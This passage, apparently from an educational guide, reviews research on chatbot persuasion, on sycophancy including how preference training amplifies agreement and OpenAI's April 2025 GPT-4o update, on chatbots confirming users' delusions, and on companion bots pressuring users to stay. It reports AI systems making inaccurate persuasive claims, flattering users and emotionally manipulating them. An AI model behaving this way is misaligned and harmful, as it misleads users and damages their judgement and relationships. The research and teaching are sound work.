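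The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation they tested.

### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

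Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than support for a candidate. On the same day in December 2025, *Nature* published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, which tested whether conversations with AI could affect support for candidates before real elections. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump ahead of the 2024 presidential election. The model had instructions to be respectful, keep to facts and fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences.

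Support for the promoted candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained after a month. The candidate's opponents moved more than supporters did. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reported that the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards her. Similar chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points before the 2025 elections there. Effects also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

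Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts fewer than one vote in a hundred. The comparison needs care because these results are in points on a scale of support, not votes. A 4-point shift does not mean that 4% of voters changed sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 24 will probably still vote the same way.

Lin and colleagues also examined what made the chatbots persuasive. Among the 27 rhetorical strategies they used, supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive. Conversations about a candidate's policies were more persuasive than those about personality. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, despite instructions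 to be truthful.

### Chatbots against expert humans

Neither study shows whether a skilled person could do as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The paper first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were instructed to supply information, and included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

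| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 paid online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
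| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the policy positions themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. They also had a financial incentive to try hard, earning more for each conversation the closer their persuasive effect came to the AI's and competing for a top prize of £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

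For the second experiment, 43 debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their own conversations had persuaded people, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

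Limiting the AI's speed and message length was more effective than coaching its opponents. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. Over six exchanges, that is nearly 1,800 words against a little over 300. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore held the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. With these limits, its estimated persuasiveness matched that of the coached debaters, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better.

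The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. Averages hide most of the differences between individual conversations, so the number of claims in one conversation would predict its outcome far less well. The limits changed length, speed and number of claims at once, but when the researchers analysed word and claim counts together, the claim count was more strongly linked to persuasion.

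The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a little over three times as much. In the June version of the paper, the ratio was nearly three. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable than the ratio, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

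Facts may not always lead people to act. The researchers cite earlier work in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, and changes in attitude did not predict changes in behaviour. In the donation experiment, they told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, which may matter more to a donor than general facts about poverty.

A single conversation can still have a small effect months later, but most of its influence fades. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

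### When the advantage shrinks

People often have no firm knowledge to set against an argument about policy. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, instead used questions with a correct answer. (Other papers cite this study, since revised, under the name Schoenegger.) Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a human who earned money for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. On each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, and participants knew that the advice might not be helpful.

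Claude was more persuasive than the humans both when it was truthful and when it was deceptive, but its lead was larger when it was deceptive. Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right, compared with 85.1% for humans, and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 35.4% for humans. Some participants would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so accuracy is a better guide to the harm. People working alone got 70% right. A truthful Claude raised this to 82% and a deceptive Claude lowered it to 55%. Truthful arguments had some advantage, correcting about 12 of every 30 wrong answers while deceptive ones spoiled about 15 of every 70 right ones, but this was not enough to protect people.

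A second experiment used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. Its overall success rate was not clearly different from that of the human persuaders, and it did better than them only when arguing for wrong answers. The researchers compared it with the humans from the first experiment, so the two groups were not randomly assigned, which makes this comparison weaker than the one with Claude. Still, it suggests that results for one model may not hold for another.

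The advantage also shrank with repetition. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each further question, which would leave it roughly 4 points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek began about 7 points ahead and had lost its lead by the end. Most of the decline came from questions where the model argued for the wrong answer. When participants had remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. They seem to have noticed it was wrong and trusted it less afterwards. Users who cannot check a chatbot's claims would not have the same chance to notice its errors.

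Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and these words were associated with successful persuasion, so Liu and colleagues suspect that it persuaded partly by sounding certain. Hackenburg and colleagues did not find this pattern in their expert experiments. Their AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders did, and accounting for wording did not reduce its lead. The evidence therefore supports the number of claims better than confident wording as an explanation for AI's persuasiveness, at least for newer models arguing about policy.

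### The dispute over personalisation

Many people fear that a chatbot will persuade them by using what it knows about them. The fear goes back to at least 2016, when the firm Cambridge Analytica was said to have targeted voters with messages built on their personal data. Tailoring a message to an individual or a group is called microtargeting. Salvi and colleagues, whose debate study appeared in the previous section, write that most scholars accept that it is powerful. Sceptics doubt its main assumption, that different people respond differently to the same message.

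An invented example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose a campaign for the driving charge is writing to equal numbers of parents and pensioners, and has one argument about clean air and another about faster buses. If the clean-air argument moves both groups by 8 points and the bus argument moves both by 6, the campaign should send everyone the clean-air argument, and knowing who is a parent doesn't help. But if the clean-air argument moves parents by 10 points and pensioners by 4, and the bus argument does the reverse, sending each group its better argument moves everyone by 10 points, compared with an average of 7 if everyone gets the same one.

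In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried several methods of personalisation. They gave models the participant's initial rating and her reasons for it, and trained models on conversations labelled with age, gender, party and other details. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than 1. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

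These results conflict less than they seem to. An experiment with a few hundred people per group can easily miss an effect of half a point, while one with tens of thousands can detect it. A small study that finds "no clear difference" is therefore compatible with the small gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The disagreement is partly about whether half a point matters. It is hardly noticeable in one person, but it might be useful to a campaign that reaches millions.

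Researchers also use "personalisation" to mean different things. In most of these experiments, it means giving the model information about someone before the conversation begins. The "non-personalised" chatbot still reads that person's messages and answers their objections, which many people would also call personal. The experiments measure only the added effect of the information given beforehand. Answering objections may explain some of the advantage of conversation over a written message, but this is uncertain too, because Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction either. None of these studies tested a chatbot that remembers what someone has confided in it over months.

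A lesson can therefore teach that hiding one's age or political party from a chatbot does little to protect against its arguments. There are still other good reasons to protect personal data. A chatbot can use a detail such as a fear of losing one's job to apply emotional pressure, which these experiments on political argument hardly tested.

### Dialogues that reduce conspiracy beliefs

Much of this research grew out of a hopeful result in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), for which Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory with GPT-4. According to Liu and colleagues, these conversations durably reduced belief in a wide range of theories, from faked moon landings to plots involving vaccines. The researchers checked again after two months. Evidence can change believers' minds, contrary to what many people had assumed. A chatbot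 can answer the particular points that convinced someone, which few friends or relatives have the knowledge or patience to do.

One criticism is that some of the effect may come from people stopping to think rather than from the evidence. Meyer and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model can weaken conspiracy beliefs merely by getting people to reflect on how uncertain they are. The later experiments on information density favour evidence as the explanation, but they dealt with policies and candidates rather than conspiracy beliefs, so they only partly answer this criticism.

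Participants might also tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this would make it hard to explain the effects that lasted for months in their own experiments. The same argument supports the conspiracy study, though less strongly, because its follow-up was shorter.

The most serious objection is that the same method can persuade people of falsehoods, as reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, 2026). In the quiz experiments, the model that improved people's answers when it argued for the truth made them worse when it argued for falsehood. Supporters can answer that a chatbot should be compared with whatever people would otherwise have read or heard, and that much political advocacy is selective or misleading. Luettgau and colleagues (2026), for instance,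 found that talking to an AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

This reply is reasonable when the chatbot is accurate, but users are poor judges of whether it is. In the expert experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also linked as closely as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The benefit therefore depends on the people who build and instruct the chatbot.

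### From paid experiments to ordinary use

In all of these experiments, researchers paid participants and told the chatbot which side to argue. Ordinary users may never have such a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their findings, because long, information-filled conversations persuade best but are also the hardest to sustain outside a survey. As mentioned earlier, few Americans ask chatbots about elections. Vargiu and Nai point out that real campaigns also surround voters with competing messages, many of which voters can ignore.

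Suspicion may also reduce the effect. In the experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried for three rounds to correct a misconception about economics, and it was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. But according to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election study shifted their views even though they knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. The section on protection covers whether a warning beforehand can help.

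Other differences could make real influence stronger than in the experiments. People may talk to the same chatbot every day, and nobody has shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or weaken, as the effect of Claude's wrong answers did in the quiz. In the experiments, the participants and the chatbot were strangers, whereas a regular user may have come to trust her chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

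The expert experiments also took place entirely in writing, which suits a language model. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their turn. A canvasser on a doorstep can use her voice and face, and a friend or family doctor can draw on an existing relationship. Without further tests, we should not assume that the finding that AI beats experts extends to those settings.

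### What a user can notice, and one check

The clearest sign of this kind of persuasion is a long run of claims that all support the same side. When the user objects, the chatbot answers with more claims and concedes nothing, even if its tone is polite. "That's an understandable worry, but" followed by four more arguments leaves the case as one-sided as before. A concession would be something like "yes, small shops near the boundary may lose trade, and the evidence on this is mixed".

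A one-sided answer is only a reason to look further. If someone asks whether the Earth is flat, a good answer is one-sided. If a user asks for the best arguments in favour of the driving charge, a one-sided answer is what she requested. One-sidedness deserves suspicion when she wanted advice on a question that reasonable people dispute.

She can then check the position by opening a new conversation and asking for the strongest case against it, without mentioning what the chatbot said before or what she thinks. The new conversation leaves out the model's earlier arguments, but it keeps the company's system prompt and may keep any stored memory. If the company might have an interest in the answer, she should ask a different company's chatbot or look for an opponent's own account.

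Next she picks the two claims that matter most to her decision and, without using any chatbot, finds the original report, statistic or law behind each one. She should check that the source exists and that it supports the claim. She can't verify a claim by asking the chatbot whether it is sure, or by relying on her own sense of whether it was honest.

Even if two claims prove correct, others may be false. When 16% of a chatbot's claims are false, the average in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, two claims picked at random will both be true about 70% of the time. At 30%, their estimate for the most persuasive combination, both will be true about half the time. Verifying claims also can't reveal what the chatbot left out, which is why the check starts with the opposing case.

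None of the experiments described here tested this check. The reasons for using it come from their findings that one-sided information persuades people and that people cannot sense which claims are false, but those findings do not show that users would do the check or make better decisions if they did. Teachers can recommend it as a sensible habit, but should not present it as proven protection.

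## Recognising a chatbot that agrees too much

The chatbots in the previous section tried to argue people out of their opinions. A chatbot can also mislead people by telling them they were right. Suppose a user pulls out of a holiday two days before it starts because she is tired, and her friend still asks her to pay her half of the cottage, as they had agreed. She asks a chatbot whether the friend is being unreasonable. It replies that she was right to listen to her own needs and that a real friend would understand. After reading this, she no longer has the doubts she had before she asked.

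This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A chatbot can agree with a user who is right, or be kind, without being sycophantic. In this case, it could sympathise with her tiredness and still tell her she owes the money. Developers rarely want a sycophantic chatbot, but their training methods can produce one.

### How training turns a slight preference into a habit

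Preference training rewards a chatbot for answers that a second model, the reward model, predicts people will choose. In a made-up example of how this can go wrong, raters see two answers to the holiday question, one that sides with the user and one that says the friend has a point. They choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time.

The reward model has to reproduce that 55%. In the most common method, the difference between the two scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so the agreeable answer scores ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, higher than the other.

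Training then pushes the chatbot towards high scores, but subtracts a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the chatbot could learn to write strange text that happens to score well. The developer sets the penalty's weight, which is 0.1 in this example. The best trade-off between score and drift multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that began by giving each answer half the time would now give the agreeable one about 88 times in 100.

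The smaller the weight, the more training can exaggerate raters' slight preferences. At a weight of 1, the model would copy the raters and agree 55% of the time. At 0.5 it would agree 60% of the time, and at 0.05 about 98%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of training. They also show that the training has little effect on a model that is already confident of the right answer. With the numbers above, a model that agreed with a false claim once in 100 answers before training would end up doing so about 7 times, rather than 88.

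Strong dislikes can also outweigh mild preferences. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers, and in nine of them they choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time. In the tenth, the agreeable answer is so fawning that only 5% choose it. Measured in log-odds, the nine mild preferences add up to about 1.8 and the one strong dislike counts for −2.9, so the average reward is higher for the honest answers.

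The proofs assume unlimited data and perfect training, but real reward models make mistakes and real training stops early. So Shapira and colleagues also tested reward models that anyone can download. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the correcting replies scored higher on the rest.

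They then had a chatbot write several drafts for each question and kept the one with the highest reward score. Writing more drafts increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. These questions had correct answers, but raters who compare advice about a quarrel have no answer key, so accuracy probably limits flattery less there.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, though they have not tested this. ChatGPT collects such ratings through its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

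### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used those ratings in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

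The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed. In the shorter account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

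OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests gave good results, but none measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it, but that trial could hardly have caught the problem, because people's liking for agreeable answers was part of the cause. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

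By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and to announce even small updates. It had not announced the April version to users, so someone who asked for advice that weekend could not have known that ChatGPT had become more agreeable since the week before.

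These accounts come from OpenAI itself, and outsiders cannot inspect the training they describe. But it had little reason to invent a story in which it overruled its own testers, and the role it gives to user ratings fits the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Restoring one version of one model did not remove sycophancy from chatbots in general. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. It looked beyond agreement with factual claims. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers that she did what was right for her, it contradicts her but still tells her what she would like to hear.

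One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. In one example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

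The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On ordinary requests for advice, humans endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The paper labels each model with its difference from the human rate, so these differences appear to be in percentage points, which would put the models' rate at about 87%.

The rates for ordinary advice also leave out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of 3,027 replies to these questions counted. The same rule applied to 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Only 1,432 of a typical model's replies to these statements took a clear side, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of such replies. Clear endorsements therefore made up roughly one in ten of all replies to these statements, which is still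 worrying.

The paper appeared in *Science* in March 2026, but its percentages describe models from 2025 or earlier, because an earlier version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reported almost the same results in October 2025. A single update changed GPT-4o's behaviour within days, so these figures may be far too high or too low for the chatbot a student uses today. Teachers should treat a sycophancy score as valid only for the model and version tested. Cheng and colleagues published their test questions, so others can repeat the measurement on newer models.

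### What agreement does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test whether sycophancy affects people. In two of them, each participant imagined being someone in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, where the community had judged that person to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a randomly assigned reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the person's behaviour.

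In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to endorse the participant's actions or to disapprove of them. The sycophantic version endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models did. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was after sycophantic replies than after disapproving ones.

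| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to an AI or a human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had a settled view of them. But after a single conversation, their willingness to repair a real relationship was still half a point, or about 10%, lower. The researchers also asked participants to write to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

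Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic chatbot. In the live conversations, they rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher, trusted its competence and integrity more (by 0.43 and 0.45 points), and were more willing to return to it with similar questions (by 0.61 points). Many described it as objective, fair or honest, and an adviser's agreement influenced people more when they saw the adviser as more objective. A company that judges a chatbot by satisfaction and repeat visits would therefore choose the sycophantic version, even though it left people less willing to apologise.

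Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much as one they believed a human had written. Whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Someone who distrusts only gushing chatbots will therefore miss a neutral, factual-sounding one that agrees with everything she says.

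One possible explanation is that the sycophantic replies referred less often to the other person and to how that person might see things. This finding was exploratory, so it suggests a cause but doesn't prove one.

The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones, and had no group that received a neutral reply or no reply. When the researchers tried out neutral replies, people often took them as approval. Disapproving replies may therefore have caused some of the gap by making people more apologetic, and the results do not show how much worse off someone is for having asked. Participants reported their intentions straight away, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

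Being less willing to apologise is not always harmful, either. In the imagined conflicts, outsiders had judged that the person was at fault, but in the live conversations the researchers heard only one side, and some participants may have been in the right. The live experiment still shows that the chatbot's instructions changed how people saw their own conduct.

### A week of conversations with Claude

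Experiments can show what agreement does to people, but they cannot show how often risky conversations happen outside the laboratory. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for them in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which gave them access that outsiders do not have, but also meant that the company was studying its own product. To protect privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

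- In reality distortion, the chatbot encourages a false picture of the world, for example by confirming that colleagues are spying on the user.
- In value judgement distortion, the user hands over moral questions, and the chatbot rules on whether she is a good person or her partner is "toxic".
- In action distortion, the chatbot makes personal decisions for the user or writes her messages, and she sends them word for word.

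The classifiers rated the *potential* for distortion, meaning the risk visible in the text. Severe reality distortion was the most common severe form, in 0.076% of conversations (roughly 1 in 1,300, according to Anthropic). On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 of them. The other two severe forms were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

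An average over all conversations understates the risk in some topics. About 40% of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of those showed moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the figure was around 8%.

Reality distortion arose mostly from sycophancy. The false belief usually came from the user, who asked the chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot emphatically agreed, and the user built further claims on that belief. In most of these conversations, the distortion grew over time. Conversations about moral verdicts usually escalated less. Users kept asking "am I wrong?" about the same situation, and the chatbot judged the other people involved after hearing only the user's side.

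Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. Users seem able to notice when advice has gone wrong, but not when they still hold a false belief.

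Training on such ratings could reward distortion, though it need not. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 invented conversations designed to elicit distortion from a chatbot. When they used the model to choose the best of several answers, distorting answers did not become much more common, despite users' enthusiasm for them, but they did not become much less common either.

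Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The rise was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic had released shortly before June. The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

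A chat log omits most of what an investigator would want to know. If a user writes that her partner reads her messages and Claude agrees, the log doesn't show whether he does, what she believed before the chat, what she did afterwards, or what she would have done without it. The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

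The user ratings have weaknesses too. Only some users leave them, each applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more honest reply. The classifiers also make mistakes. More than 95% of the classifiers' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. The rates describe Claude in late 2025 and may not hold for other chatbots, which attract different users and behave differently.

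### Delusions during heavy chatbot use

In the most serious of these conversations, Claude confirmed beliefs that looked like delusions. Some users described plots against them by relatives, colleagues or intelligence services, and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Others believed they were prophets or divine beings, and Claude assured them that they were. It rarely suggested that they speak to a professional.

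In a group of about 50 cases, users acted on what they had come to believe by ending relationships, sending accusing messages or preparing public announcements. Some lost money or became isolated. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended.

Reports from outside Anthropic describe similar events. Sharma and colleagues cite Østergaard and colleagues (2025), who linked long exchanges with chatbots to delusional beliefs and later harm. Newspapers have reported on people who lost touch with reality while using ChatGPT, and Cheng and colleagues mention cases that involved self-harm and suicide. Such reports can establish that a chatbot confirmed a delusion, and sometimes the order of events, but not that the person would have stayed well without the chatbot.

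It is so hard to establish whether chatbots cause psychosis partly because they now have so many users that many people will become ill while using them, whatever the chatbots do. If, for illustration, 20 in every 100,000 people had a first psychotic episode each year, that would be 200,000 people a year among a billion users, or almost 4,000 a week. Many of them would have long, strange conversations in their chat histories.

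The other is that illness can lead to heavy use. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep little, avoid friends and look for anyone who will listen at night. The long conversations would then be a symptom. Both may be true, if the illness comes first and a chatbot that agrees makes it worse or harder to recover from. The growing distortion that Sharma and colleagues observed within single conversations fits this account, but it would also fit an illness that was getting worse by itself.

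One hypothesis is that memory, warmth and agreement do more harm together than any of them does alone. Agreement would confirm a user's belief, memory would bring it back in later conversations as though it were settled, and warmth would make the user more inclined to trust the chatbot than her worried family. The evidence for the three parts is uneven. Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the part about agreement, but only for everyday conflicts, not delusions. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

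The evidence for warmth is weaker still. In the experiment that tested it, a friendly tone did not detectably add to the effect of sycophancy, but participants read only one reply, so the experiment could not test the effect of an attachment that forms over months. In the Claude data, users who showed strong attachment to the chatbot were more likely to have adopted a distortion or acted on it. This may be because attachment makes people easier to mislead, or because people in trouble become attached. None of these studies varied all three features together.

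Researchers cannot ethically try to cause delusions, but a company could randomly give some users a version that agrees less or has no memory, and compare how often alarming conversations occur. Until someone does, a lesson can say that chatbots sometimes confirm delusions and may make them worse, but it should not say that chatbots are known to cause psychosis in healthy people. Someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed a plot or a mission to her needs help from a person she trusts and a doctor, and an exercise in comparing answers cannot replace that help.

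### Signs of sycophancy, and a way to test for it

In an ordinary disagreement, the most useful sign is whether the chatbot considers the other person's side. A reply to the holiday question that never mentions what the friend paid, or why she might be upset, leaves out half of the dispute. If the chatbot calls the friend selfish or manipulative, it is claiming more than it can know from one account of one quarrel.

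Another sign is that the chatbot changes its verdict without new information. If it says the user should pay, then says she owes nothing after she replies "I don't think that's right", it has changed its answer because she was displeased. Praise for her question or her honesty is a weaker sign, since sound advice can also follow flattery. Her feeling that the answer was fair is poor evidence that it was, because participants in the experiments called sycophantic chatbots fair too.

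She can test the verdict by presenting the same dispute from the friend's side. She opens a new conversation, with memory switched off if the service allows it, and writes as the friend: "We booked a cottage together. Two days before we were due to leave, she cancelled because she was tired. I've asked her to pay her half, as we agreed. Am I being unreasonable?" She should keep the facts and the closing question the same in both versions, and include the reasons the friend would give, because a weak version of the friend's side will produce a misleading result.

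If the chatbot tells each woman that she is right, it is siding with whoever is speaking, and neither answer helps to settle the matter. Shapira and colleagues' explanation of training predicts this, because a preference for agreeing with the user can push its answers to opposite sides of the same question. If the chatbot says in both conversations that the user should pay, its answer at least does not depend on who is asking. It may still be wrong, since she gave both accounts and they may leave out the same facts.

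Nobody in the studies described here tried this comparison, so there is no measurement of how often it exposes sycophancy or changes what people do. It is also unsuitable when the other person has threatened or hurt the user, because the user then needs help, not a balanced verdict. For a quarrel about a cottage, it takes five minutes. Writing the friend's message may help even if the chatbot's second answer is useless, because it makes the user consider the point of view that sycophantic replies tend to leave out.

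## Recognising emotional pressure to keep talking, paying or sharing

Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new city talks to a companion chatbot every evening. It asks how her interview went and remembers her sister's name. When she writes one night that she is going to bed, it replies that the nights are long without her and that there is something it has been meaning to tell her. She stays for another twenty minutes. The chatbot has made her curious and made leaving feel unkind, without arguing with her or telling her she was right about anything.

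Manipulation begins when a service uses a person's attachment to its chatbot to override a decision they have already made, such as going to bed, not spending money or keeping something private. Attachment is not in itself a sign of manipulation.

### What a company gains from attachment

Many companion services sell subscriptions and extras. Replika and Kindroid, for example, charge for better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content, according to *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026). In an invented example, a service costs $10 a month and 10% of its subscribers cancel every month, so the average subscriber stays for ten months and pays $100. If attachment cuts cancellations to 8%, the average subscriber stays for twelve and a half months and pays $125. A company therefore has a financial reason to care about the moment when a user thinks of leaving.

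Some services also earn more when users spend more time on them. Longer conversations leave room for more advertisements, and a service that limits free messages can ask for money when a user reaches the limit halfway through a conversation. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described such limits. A company that charges a flat subscription has less reason to prolong each conversation, because it pays for the computing power behind every reply and gains more when users keep subscribing than when they talk for longer.

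Private information is also valuable to companies, which can use intimate conversations to refine their models. The models may then become better at getting users to confide in them.

Even with these incentives, a chatbot may plead with departing users without anyone having told it to, since training can produce such habits unintentionally. But large differences between apps suggest that companies' choices matter.

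### Design choices that build attachment and use it

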